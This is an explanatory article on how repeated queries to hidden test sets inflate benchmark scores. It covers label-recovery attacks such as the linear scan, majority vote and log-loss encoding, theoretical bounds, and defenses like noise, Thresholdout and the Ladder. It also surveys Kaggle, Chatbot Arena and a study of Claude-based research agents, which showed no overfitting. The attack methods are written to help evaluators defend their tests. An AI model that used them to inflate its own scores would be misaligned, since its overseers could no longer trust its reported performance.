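Rounding scores to whole percentages means the submitter needs about ten extra queries. For example, a list with 504 right answers shows as 50%, and one with 505 shows as 51%. If the submitter has a list with 504 right answers and changes one answer, the display moves to 51% if the new answer is right and stays at 50% if it is wrong. To find a list at such a threshold, the submitter first flips every answer in a list, which normally changes the displayed percentage. The submitter then flips only some of the answers to learn which half of the list contains the change, and keeps halving that block until one answer is left. After that, each query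 reveals one label, as before.

Rounding reduces the maximum information one score can reveal. A score rounded to a whole percentage has 101 possible values, so recovering 1,000 labels takes at least 151 queries, compared with at least 101 when scores are unrounded. Rounding makes the most sophisticated group schemes harder to carry out but has little effect on simple ones.

Rounding hinders the majority-vote attack even less. On 1,000 questions, the scores of random lists typically vary by 1.6 points, much more than the half point that rounding can add or remove. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack survives any error up to about 1/√n, which is 3.2 points here. When they wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimal places, which would not stop the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion items. The simple version of the attack uses only whether each list scored above or below half, so a server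 that returned only "pass" or "fail", with the pass mark at 50%, would be enough.

Log-loss is also hard to protect by rounding. Servers usually keep submitted probabilities at least a tiny distance, such as 10⁻¹⁵, from 0 and 1 to prevent infinite penalties. Even then, the label of one question out of 100 can change the score by up to 0.345. A submitter could choose probabilities so that the labels of six questions change the score by 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. Each combination of those six labels then gives a different score, even if the server rounds to two decimals. Recovering all 100 labels this way would take 17 queries, fewer than the 40 that Lindström's construction needs with exact accuracy scores.

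Adding random noise to log-loss has a similar weakness, because the submitter can choose more extreme probabilities until the differences between scores exceed the noise. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues, one query could reliably recover twelve labels when the noise was 0.01 and six when it was 1. With more queries, they again recovered every label. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021) also reports single-query and multi-query attacks on noisy scores.

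### Scoring a hidden subset

Kaggle bases public scores on an undisclosed part of the test, but this doesn't stop a linear scan, because changing an answer outside that part doesn't change the score. In the version of our test with 30 public and 70 private questions, about 100 queries would identify the 30 public questions and reveal their labels, but would not reveal the labels of the other 70.

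The majority vote works even if the attacker doesn't try to find the scored subset. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which counted towards the public score. By the formula above, 1,000 random lists should raise the public score to about 65%, while expected accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stays at 50%.

For log-loss, Whitehill describes a version of his attack for a fixed hidden subset and tests it in simulation. This version is less convenient because the submitter can't use the recovered labels to climb the leaderboard until the end.

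### Letter grades

A grade from A to F, with no E, has five possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits. At that rate, finding all 100 labels would take at least 44 queries. Feldman and colleagues prove an upper limit on how far any attack can raise a score. They note that this limit depends only on how many bits the feedback contains, so it applies to rounded scores, grades and any other coarse feedback.

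The protection grades give in practice depends on where the grade boundaries lie. If everything below 60% is an F, a submitter who guesses on a test of 1,000 questions will get an F every time, since the chance of guessing 600 right is less than one in a billion. The majority vote then fails, because the grades don't show which lists of guesses were luckier.

On our 100-question test, however, about one random list in 35 scores at least 60. Once a submitter has found one, they can change answers until one more wrong answer would lower the grade, then test the other answers one by one, as with rounding. A submitter whose model scores about 60% can start near the boundary on a test of any length. The same applies to log-loss if the server converts it to grades. Each query then reveals at most 2.3 bits, but a submitter who knows the grade boundaries can choose probabilities that put the possible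 scores on either side of a boundary.

A server can also withhold most scores. Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it clearly beats the submitter's previous best.

### More than two possible answers

Yes-or-no questions are the easiest to attack. On a multiple-choice test with four options, if changing an answer from A to B leaves the score unchanged, the label is C or D, and a linear scan needs another query to determine which. The scan averages one and a half queries per question, or about 150 for 100 questions.

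The majority vote loses more. A low-scoring list is no longer as useful as a high-scoring one, because knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't show which of the others is right. Feldman and colleagues prove that with m options, the gain over guessing from k queries can't exceed roughly

√(k / (mn)),

ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as k is below about n/m. Beyond that point the limit is roughly k/n, or about one extra correct answer per query.

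Their own practical attack fell short of this limit, so it was unclear whether the number of queries needed for a given small gain grows with m or with m². Acharya and Suresh settled the question with an efficient attack that nearly matches the limit. With ten times as many options, it needs about ten times as many queries. They also found that choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, so the submitter can prepare all k lists beforehand, as long as the final answers take the scores into account. Log-loss attacks also slow down as m grows, because a group of m-way questions has many more possible keys to tell apart. Whitehill could handle six three-way labels at once but never found suitable probabilities for seven.

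These results assume that the submitter starts out guessing. Real submitters usually have a decent model, which they can use to identify uncertain questions and plausible answers. Feldman and colleagues measured how much this helps on ImageNet, a benchmark with 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories, using a model that got 75.1% right. Each figure is the gain after 5,200 simulated queries.

- Using the model's probabilities for every image raised its score by 0.42 points.
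- Attacking only the 10,000 images about which the model was least confident raised it by 1.44 points.
- Also choosing only between the model's two favourite categories for each of those images raised it by 3.0 points.

The last step reduces a choice among 1,000 categories to something close to a yes-or-no choice. Still, a gain of three points is modest for 5,200 queries. With the same number of queries on a yes-or-no test of 50,000 questions, the majority vote would gain about 10 points, though from a baseline of 50%. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the number of categories helps explain why ImageNet has held up so well under heavy use, and that a well-meaning researcher is unlikely to carry out such an elaborate attack by accident.

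### Labels are not ability

Recovering all 100 answers to our test doesn't help a submitter answer new questions. In the second stage of Whitehill's contest, Kaggle enlarged the test set but at first scored only the original 512 images, so he kept his perfect score for about two weeks. The final ranking used the whole set, three quarters of which was new. He had given each category a probability of one third on the new images, and he fell from 4th place to 225th.

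Recovered labels can, however, help a submitter train a better model if the submitter also has the questions. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, warn that participants may reconstruct the leaderboard's labels to get more training data for their final submission. In the cancer contest, the 512 recovered labels would have added 28% to the 1,821 training images given to everyone. A classifier trained on the larger set might well have done better on new patients too. Its final score would then have accurately measured the classifier's performance, but it would have been an unfair way to compare the contestant's skill with that of rivals who had trained on less data.

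## How many adaptive queries can a held-out set bear?

Attacks such as the majority vote show how far a submitter can inflate a score. An evaluator also needs an upper limit on the inflation that any method, known or unknown, could achieve. Researchers have proved such limits for several types of scoring server. They depend on the number of hidden items, the number of queries, and how much each answer reveals.

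### Models fixed in advance

If a developer settles on a model before seeing any score from the test, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading score:

Pr( |score − true accuracy| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n).

True accuracy here means generalized accuracy, n is the number of items, and ε is the size of the error as a fraction. With 100 items, the chance of an error above 13.6 points is at most 5%. Using two standard errors gives a narrower margin of 10 points but relies on a normal approximation, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number of items and any accuracy.

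For several models, the evaluator can add the union bound: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances. With k models, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

On a test of 10,000 items with δ = 5%, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It scales as √(log k / n) for k models and n items, so it grows very slowly with the number of models. Elder (2017) notes in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* that a contest organiser is in this position when computing the final private scores, because everyone has already submitted. The organiser can therefore accurately score a number of models that is exponential in the number of items.

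These margins cover the highest-scoring model too, but its score will usually be towards the top of its margin. Suppose a developer tests 27 models on 400 items, and all 27 have a true accuracy of 50%. The standard error is 2.5 points, and the highest of 27 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2 standard errors above the mean. The top model will therefore score on average about 5 points above its true accuracy, even though the developer adapted nothing to the test. The union bound allows for an error of up to 9.3 points here.

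Doubling the inflation to 10 points would take nearly 20,000 models. The inflation is smaller when the models make many of the same mistakes, as versions of one model tend to. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.75, the best score of the 27 would be inflated by only 2.5 points.

### Models chosen after seeing scores

The union bound requires a list of models that doesn't depend on the hidden items. An adaptive submitter's models don't meet this requirement, because the second model depends on the first score, which depends on those items. The evaluator can still use the bound by counting every model the submitter might have sent.

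Suppose the submitter follows some fixed procedure for turning past scores into the next model. On a test of 10,000 items, the first score has 10,001 possible values, so there are at most 10,001 possible second models. There are at most 10,001² possible third models, and so on. The scores determine which of these the submitter actually sends, but each possible model exists on paper before anyone looks at the hidden items. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each, and the union bound covers them all. If there are N possible models, the margin is

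ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

For ten adaptive queries, N is about 10,001⁹ and the margin is 6.6 points, compared with 1.7 for ten models fixed in advance. For 100 adaptive queries, the margin is 21 points, compared with 2.0 for 100 fixed models. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* states the argument in terms of description length. If b bits are enough to record everything the submitter has seen, the margin has to cover at most 2^b models.

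Each additional query multiplies N by the same factor, so the margin grows as √(k/n), apart from a logarithmic term. The majority-vote attack inflates scores at about this rate, so no better guarantee is possible for a server that returns plain scores. If the scores had unlimited precision, there would be no guarantee. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) gives a two-query example in which the trailing digits of the first answer encode the whole data set and the second query exploits this.

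An evaluator could avoid adaptivity by splitting the test into k parts and using a fresh part for each query. Every score would then be unbiased, but each would rest on only n/k items. With 10,000 items and 100 queries, each score would use 100 items and have a standard error of up to 5 points. Smith gives the largest error across all the queries under splitting as about √(k log k / n). In the worst case, then, reusing the whole test with plain scores is about as bad as splitting it.

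Splitting works much better if the submitter sends models in a few large batches. The models in a batch are fixed before any scores come back, so a batch needs only one part of the test, however many models it contains. With r batches, the error is about √(r log k / n). The majority vote needs two batches, one for the random lists and one for the combined answer. An evaluator who scored the second batch on the second half of the items would see the combined answer fall back to about 50%. Smith also reports a more elaborate method that has the same error rate even if the evaluator doesn't know where the batches begin and end.

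### How noise helps

An evaluator who can't control the batches can add random noise to the scores. The theory comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to publish statistics about groups of people without revealing much about any one person. A method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in a single item, and any set E of possible outputs,

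Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^p · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + q,

where p and q are small numbers. Swapping one test item for another then makes almost no difference to what the submitter is likely to see. A submitter who can't tell which items are in the test can't fit a model to them.

Differential privacy is useful against adaptive submitters because nothing they do with the answers afterwards can weaken the protection, and because the privacy loss builds up slowly over repeated queries. If each query has a privacy loss of p, the total after k queries is about p√k, even if each query depends on earlier answers.

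If a server's answers are private and close to the real scores on the hidden items, they are also close to the models' true accuracies. This result is called a "transfer theorem". *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proved the first version. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) showed that weaker privacy is enough, so the server can add less noise.

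The right amount of noise follows from a short calculation, leaving out constants and logarithms:

1. The server adds noise of typical size σ to each score, so each answer is off by about σ.
2. Changing one item moves a plain score by at most 1/n. Noise of size σ hides this with a privacy loss of about 1/(σn) per query, or √k/(σn) after k queries.
3. By the transfer theorem, the submitter can overfit by about the same amount, √k/(σn).
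4. More noise increases the first error and reduces the second. The best compromise makes them equal, which gives σ = k^(1/4)/√n.

The total error is therefore about k^(1/4)/√n. Sixteen times as many queries would double this error, but would quadruple the error with plain scores. An evaluator with 10,000 items who can tolerate an error of 5 points could answer about 25 queries with plain scores and about 625 with noisy ones. With 100 items and a tolerance of 20 points, the evaluator could answer about 4 with plain scores and 16 with noisy ones. The formulas omit constants that could change all of these numbers considerably.

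Gaussian noise of this size is enough, according to Smith, but an occasional answer will be far off. *A bounded-noise mechanism for differential privacy* (2020) describes a mechanism that achieves an error of the same order with noise that never exceeds a fixed limit.

### Thresholdout

Adding noise to every answer is wasteful when most of the submitter's models haven't overfitted. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* describes an algorithm called Thresholdout, which draws on the hidden items only when it has to. The evaluator needs a public set of items as well as a hidden set, and chooses a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. Thresholdout then works as follows:

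1. It adds random noise to T. This keeps the submitter from finding the exact threshold by trial and error.
2. When a model arrives, it calculates the model's scores on the public and hidden items, and the gap between them.
3. It compares the gap with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for each comparison.
4. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the public score. The submitter could have calculated this without help, and learns only that the hidden score is close to it.
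5. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the hidden score plus noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. For a model that scores 74% on the public items and 72% on the hidden ones, Thresholdout returns 74% and the budget stays the same. If the submitter then trains a model on the public items, and it scores 96% on them but 71% on the hidden ones, Thresholdout returns something like 70% or 72% and the budget falls by one.

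The number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of queries, and roughly with the square root of the number of queries that overfit. A submitter whose queries rarely overfit could therefore make a very large number of them.

The proven guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that all of 1,000 answers are within 10 points of the truth, with a budget of ten overfitted models. The paper's formula then requires a hidden set of about 17 million items. The paper chose some of its constants for simplicity, so a more careful analysis would reduce this number, but it would almost certainly still be more items than experts could write by hand.

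Thresholdout suits a statistician who tries many analyses on a public sample and occasionally overfits. It is less suited to a developer whose model has memorized the public questions, because the gap between the model's public and held-out scores would exceed the threshold on almost every query and use up the budget in the first few.

### A ceiling near n² queries

With noisy scores, the error formula reaches 100 points when k = n². Two papers from 2014, one by Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman and the other by Thomas Steinke and Ullman, showed that no efficient server with n items, whatever algorithm it uses, can give even roughly accurate answers to more than about n² adaptive queries from a worst-case submitter.

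In the proof's attack, as Elder describes it, the submitter asks questions that the server can answer accurately only by using its own items, so the answers gradually reveal which items it has. The submitter then asks a question to which those items give a misleading answer.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- The submitter knows the whole population from which the items came, while the server has only its sample.
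- The server has to answer every query with reasonable accuracy.
- Either the server has limited computing time and one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most of cryptography relies on), or the items have a very large number of attributes, of the order of n².

The limit on computing time matters because a server with unlimited time can do far better. Smith describes a method whose error grows only with the logarithm of k, but its running time is proportional to the number of possible items, which is astronomically large for questions written in ordinary language.

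Elder objects to the first assumption. A contestant who already knew the whole population would have nothing to learn from the contest, so the proof may have little bearing on real contests. Kobbi Nissim and Uri Stemmer tried to remove the imbalance by using encryption to stop the server from working out facts that are, in principle, available to both sides. Elder replies that the contestant still has the same advantage, because the server can't feasibly compute those facts. In his own version of the problem, both sides start with the same beliefs about the population, but a large family of methods, including the counterparts of the noisy server, still fails on one specially constructed problem after roughly n⁴ queries.

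His objection is a good reason not to treat n² as a law about real contests. But it doesn't show that servers returning plain scores are safe, since Whitehill recovered Kaggle's labels without any special knowledge of the patients. The n² ceiling is also too high to matter for most evaluators. It is 10,000 queries for a test of 100 items and 100 million for a test of 10,000, and the errors would become unacceptable long before either number was reached.

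### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid the ceiling by asking the server to do less. A leaderboard doesn't need an accurate score for every submission, only for the best one so far. They define the leaderboard error as

max over t of | min(R_D(f₁), …, R_D(f_t)) − R_t |,

where R_D(f) is the true error rate of model f, and R_t is the figure on the leaderboard after submission t. The server can make this small without saying anything about the submissions that didn't improve on the best. As Blum and Hardt explain, this small change is enough to escape the hardness result, which applies to servers that must answer every query.

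Their algorithm, the Ladder, takes one setting, a step size η:

1. Set the recorded best error rate R₀ to infinity.
2. When submission t arrives, calculate its error rate on the hidden items.
3. If this is lower than R_(t−1) by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and record it as R_t.
4. Otherwise, leave the record unchanged, so that R_t = R_(t−1).
5. Show the submitter R_t.

Suppose the step is 5 points and a submitter sends four models with error rates of 38%, 36%, 31% and 33%. The Ladder shows 40%, 40%, 30% and 30%. The second model did better than the first, but the submitter never finds out, and small improvements like this one go unrewarded even when they are real.

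The proof counts possible transcripts. With a step of 5 points, the record can take only 21 values between 0 and 100%, and it can only fall, so it changes at most 21 times however many models the submitter sends. The timing and new value of each change are enough to reconstruct the whole transcript, because every other answer repeats the one before.

In general there are about 1/η changes. Each has at most k possible times and about 1/η possible values, so the logarithm of the number of transcripts is about (1/η)·log(k/η). Putting this into the formula with N gives an overfitting error of about √(log(k/η) / (ηn)). The step adds a further error of up to η. A small step reveals too much and a large one is too coarse, and the best compromise gives a leaderboard error of order

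(log(kn) / n)^(1/3).

The error bound now grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so a submitter gains little by sending more. Blum and Hardt also prove that no server can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k / n) for k models and n test items, even when all the models are fixed in advance. If one of the k models is slightly better than the rest, which all guess, then with too few items chance will make some of the others look just as good, and no way of processing the scores can tell them apart.

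The majority vote gains little against the Ladder. Each random list that beats the best score so far raises the score the next one must beat, and the submitter soon stops getting feedback. In Blum and Hardt's simulation with 4,000 scored labels, the Ladder's reported score stayed within the range expected from chance alone.

Choosing η in advance is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets the step itself. It compares the new model with the previous best item by item, and accepts the new one if its lead exceeds the standard error of the difference. Suppose two models disagree on 40 of 400 items, and the new one is right on 24 of those. Its lead is 2 points and the standard error is about 1.6, so the server reports an improvement. The test is lenient, with a significance level of about 0.15, and its justification is partly heuristic. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions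 from a Kaggle contest through this version, the top of the ranking changed only slightly, and the changes weren't statistically significant.

### A way to keep the Ladder talking

A submitter who knows some of the answers can get more feedback from the Ladder. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, calls this the shifted majority attack. Suppose the submitter knows half the answers. They first answer all of those wrong on purpose and guess the rest. In each later submission, they correct a few of the known answers and guess the rest again. These corrections bring the score close to the next step each time, so whether the recorded best score changes depends on how lucky the guesses were.

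Hardt proves that no leaderboard whose announced scores stay close to the real scores on the hidden items can achieve an error below the order of n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder lowers the error to about n^(−0.4) by adding noise both to the comparison with the previous best score and to the score it announces.

In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n neutralized most of the majority attack. That is 3 percentage points on a test of 10,000 items, which an evaluator might accept, but 30 points on a test of 100 items, which would make the leaderboard useless.

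The table applies the formulas to a test of 10,000 items. It leaves out constant factors, so the growth along each row is more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| What the server does | Order of the error | 100 queries | 10,000 queries | 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores models fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| Returns plain scores to an adaptive submitter | √(k/n) | 10 points | No useful limit | No useful limit |
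| Adds noise to every score | k^(1/4)/√n | 3 points | 10 points | 32 points |
| Uses the Ladder | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 11 points | 12 points | 13 points |
| Uses the Shaky Ladder | log(k)^(2/5) · log(kn)^(1/5) / n^(2/5) | 8 points | 11 points | 13 points |

Noisy scores have the better guarantee for a modest number of queries. The Ladder's coarse feedback is worth accepting when submitters can make almost unlimited queries. The Shaky Ladder has lost its advantage by a million queries because its logarithmic factors are larger, and restoring that advantage would require a larger test set.

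### One bit per query

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, simplify the Ladder further and test it on AI research agents. After each submission, their server returns only "improved" or "not improved", without a score, and an improvement of any size counts. Before the test begins, the evaluator sets a maximum number of queries, T, and a maximum number of improvements, K.

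The first submission always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. By the time of improvement number j, the submitter has learned only where the other j − 1 improvements fell among the remaining queries. The number of possible transcripts is therefore at most

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to choose j − 1 positions out of T − 1. Each possible transcript leads to one model, which doesn't otherwise depend on the hidden items. To see why, imagine running the submitter's procedure with a prepared list of answers instead of a real server. The same list always produces the same model. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a margin for the best model at improvement j:

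ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) ).

Here δ_j is the share of the total failure probability that the evaluator assigns to improvement j. The experiments used T = 50, K = 7 and a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among the seven improvements.

| Improvement | Possible transcripts | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.4 points | 17 points |
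| Seventh | About 14 million | 4.7 points | 33 points |

With 5,000 items the guarantee is useful. If the same 50 queries had returned exact accuracy scores, the counting argument would give a margin of about 21 points. Removing only the cap on improvements would let the submitter see any of 2⁴⁹ sequences of answers and raise the margin to 6.1 points.

With 100 items, a model that scores 80% at the seventh improvement might have a true accuracy of 47%, a margin of 33 points. Most of this uncertainty does not come from adaptivity, since the margin is already 17 points at the first improvement, when the submitter has learned nothing. An evaluator with such a small test therefore can't get a precise result by returning less information.

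The margins shrink when a model is nearly always right, because its score then varies less between samples of items. Bertran and colleagues use a sharper inequality that accounts for this. For a model with 94% accuracy on 5,000 images, it reduced the margin at the last improvement from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 points below and 2.0 above.

The evaluator can publish the best model's score with this margin at the end of the run. If the submitter then keeps querying the same test, they also know the published score, so the count of possible transcripts no longer holds. The count also fails if the evaluator picks the budgets after seeing how many improvements there were.

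### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume the hidden items are independent draws from one population. Questions about the same passage violate this assumption, as they do for the standard error. If a 100-question test has five questions on each of 20 passages, and a model tends to get all five right or all five wrong, the test gives little more information than 20 independent items would. The one-bit margin at the first improvement would then be about 38 points instead of 17.

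Experts wrote or chose the questions in many benchmarks one by one, so the questions aren't a random sample of anything. For these benchmarks, the formulas describe how the model would do on further questions produced in the same way, which may differ from the questions its users will ask.

The simple form of Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that each item contributes between 0 and 1 to the score. Accuracy satisfies this, but log-loss doesn't. Even with the usual lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵ on submitted probabilities, the log-loss on one item can reach about 34.5, which makes the margin about 34.5 times as wide.

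The counting arguments also assume that the submitter learns about the hidden items only from the server's answers. Submitters can break this assumption by opening several accounts or sharing results. If ten teams each used up the one-bit budgets on the same 5,000 items and pooled what they learned, the margin for the last model would be roughly 13 points instead of 4.7. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, which removes the need to know who is behind each account.

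The hidden items may also have been in a language model's training data. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee would not hold in that case. On tasks such as ImageNet, they barred their agents from using pretrained models, whose training data might have overlapped with the test set. They argue that their agents' gradual progress makes memorization unlikely, but accept that only newly collected data could settle whether it occurred. The guarantee would also fail if a developer had kept questions from an earlier test.

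## Does repeated querying inflate scores in practice?

The mathematical limits on adaptive queries describe the worst a submitter could do. Most researchers only want a better model, and the limits don't show how much these researchers inflate scores by accident. The first large checks, in 2018 and 2019, found very little inflation. More recent evidence from chatbot rankings and AI research agents is mixed.

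### New tests for old benchmarks

By 2018, researchers had been comparing image classifiers for years on the same two benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a set of tiny pictures in ten categories). Each team could see which published models had scored well and build on those, so the whole field behaved like a single submitter using earlier scores to choose what to try next.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures for collecting images. Existing models did noticeably worse on the new images. Overfitting to the original test sets could explain the drop, but so could the new images being slightly harder.

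Comparing models helps to tell the two apart. Suppose an older model scores 85% on the old test and a newer one scores 95%. If part of the newer model's 10-point lead comes from luck on the old images, the lead should shrink on new ones. According to a summary by Bertran and colleagues, improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) reported an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 alone, in which the best models had a larger lead on the new images than on the old ones.

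Recht and colleagues found no more adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, although CIFAR-10 was more likely to show it. CIFAR-10 is small enough for many researchers to experiment with, whereas ImageNet required computing power that many groups lacked.

This method can't detect overfitting that helps every model equally. If reuse had added two points to every score, the gaps between models would be the same on old and new images. The results also come from only two image classification benchmarks, and most of the models were of one type.

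### A hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle competitions usually draw their public and private test items from the same pool, which avoids the problem of harder new items. Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each and measured overfitting by the drop from public to private score.

The most popular of the competitions scored by accuracy received 35,247 submissions on 249,344 public items. When a server returns plain scores, the worst-case inflation is on the order of √(k/n), about 38 points here, but the public and private scores were almost the same.

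The speech recognition competition is a more demanding case because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. A single submitter who used that many queries only to recover the public labels could have learned most or all of them. But among the top tenth of submissions, private scores tended to be slightly higher than public ones.

A competition to predict insurance purchases showed more sign of overfitting. Its top submissions were correct about 55% of the time, and their public scores were about one percentage point higher than their private scores. With 59,657 public items and 139,199 private ones, chance would typically produce a gap of about a quarter of a point, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

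Roelofs and colleagues also calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as each submission's. In the four competitions with the most submissions, improbably large gaps were most common among the top scorers and least common among teams' first submissions, which is the pattern adaptation would produce. But with hundreds of thousands of items, even a gap too small to matter can be statistically significant.

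Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, 29 had an average gap of no more than about two points in either direction. Of the other five, the robot-surface competition had public and private items that weren't comparable, one had a public test of only 90 items, two had private tests of 209 and 100 items, and one used brain recordings from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these as outliers and suggest that 10,000 items is a reasonable minimum for a test set.

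Leaving out the smallest tests makes sense for studying whether researchers overfit, since noise alone could explain the gaps. But it also means that the Kaggle results provide little evidence that a 100-question test is safe from score inflation through repeated querying.

Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable. Their data are weak evidence on this because Kaggle did limit resubmissions. Participants also knew that private items would decide the winner, so anyone who used their submissions to fit the public score hurt their own chances.

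### Similar models make similar mistakes

One explanation for the lack of overfitting is that researchers' models resemble each other. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers tend to be right and wrong on the same images. They showed in theory and in experiments that this similarity lets researchers reuse a test set more times before overfitting to it.

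When a researcher compares two models, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the result. If the two models are equally good, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(d / n),

where d is the fraction of items on which exactly one of them is right. Take two models with 75% accuracy and a test of 10,000 items. If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be 0.375 and the standard error about 0.6 points. If they matched on 85% of the items, d would be 0.15 and the standard error about 0.4 points. That is the precision the evaluator would otherwise get from a test two and a half times as large. A researcher who keeps the better of two similar models therefore picks up less luck.

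Mania and colleagues point out that two similar models, matching on 85% of items, can still differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. That is nearly as much as accuracy on ImageNet improved from 2012 to 2019 by one common measure. They also note that higher accuracy makes a test set harder to overfit, so overfitting may become less of a problem as a field advances. But they didn't know why the models were so similar, or whether models were as similar outside image classification.

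A submitter could also avoid this protection on purpose by using a majority-vote attack. Its random lists are unrelated to one another, so similarity doesn't slow the attack.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models using ratings computed from visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and picks the better one. Visitors keep entering new prompts, so a developer can't memorize a fixed test, but it can still try several versions of a model and choose which result to publish.

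*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies tested multiple private variants of their models on a leaderboard without the public knowing. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. These companies could withdraw scores they didn't like, so the leaderboard compared their best attempt with other companies' only attempt.

The size of the advantage is in dispute. LMArena, which operates the Arena, rejects the claim that testing variants privately can add 100 points to a rating in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the 100-point figure comes from a simulation that draws ratings from a normal distribution and keeps the highest of 20, so the result depends entirely on how widely the simulated ratings vary. When the critics simulated many identical submissions to the Arena, the differences were negligible even after 50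 variants.

A rough calculation suggests that choosing the best of many identical variants inflates the score only slightly. Suppose each variant receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. On the usual rating scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, the standard error is about 6 points. The best of 27 identical variants would on average be rated about 13 points too high, which raises its expected win rate by less than two percentage points. Gaining 100 points by choosing the best of 20 variants would require their ratings to have a standard deviation of more than 50 points.

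Real variants differ, though, and a company would have little reason to test 27 identical ones. One might give longer answers and another friendlier ones, and voters may prefer some styles by a wide margin. Much of the winner's higher rating would then reflect a real preference among Arena voters. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators argue that private testing is a good thing if it helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences".

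That defence is reasonable for a company that wants to please Arena visitors. It is less convincing if readers treat the ranking as a measure of general quality. It also doesn't address fairness, since a company that can test 27 styles is more likely to find a popular one than a company that can test only one.

Access to the Arena's data raises a similar problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. In its experiments, training on even a limited amount of extra Arena data improved performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of prompts. This is a relative gain, so a rise in win rate from 20% to about 42% would count as 112%. The experiments don't measure how much of any company's actual Arena rating came from access to this data.

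The two sides also disagree about who benefits, though neither disputes the private testing itself. The paper puts open-source models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, while LMArena puts it at 40.9% because it counts models such as Llama, whose weights anyone can download.

### Research agents that see only scores

An AI agent can keep submitting long after a person would have given up, so it might overfit more. Bertran and colleagues, whose one-bit server has the tightest guarantee for small query budgets, tested this. They gave agents built on Claude Opus a machine-learning task and a training set. The agents could submit models for scoring on a validation set they couldn't see. A further holdout set stayed hidden throughout.

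The eight tasks included predicting income from census data, classifying images, and training a small language model. Most validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 items. The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and use the metric to choose among them. Some runs lasted several hundred rounds, but on all eight tasks the validation and holdout scores stayed close together.

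The researchers then repeated the tasks with one-bit feedback ("improved" or "not improved"). Across three runs per task, agents given this feedback did as well on the holdout set as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents apparently made little use of the exact numbers. They benefited mostly from learning which of two quite different approaches worked better, and one bit is enough to convey that.

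A second experiment tested whether the agents' successful strategies depended on quirks of the validation set. After a run, another agent read the full log and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens, roughly a line of text. A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data. At 38 of 41 points where the first agent had set a new best result, the fresh agent's model came within 5% of that result or beat it. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where the summary left out details that mattered.

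A line of text can name a model design and a few training settings, but it is too short to hold the answers to thousands of validation items, so the strategies seem to have been good in general. Without the summary, the fresh agents did only about as well as the first agent had on its first attempt.

The formal guarantee from this experiment is much weaker than the result suggests. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the 32-token limit gives a margin of about 20 points on either side. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every 32-token string as equally likely when only a small fraction describe a sensible strategy. The bound also applies to the fresh agent's model, not the original.

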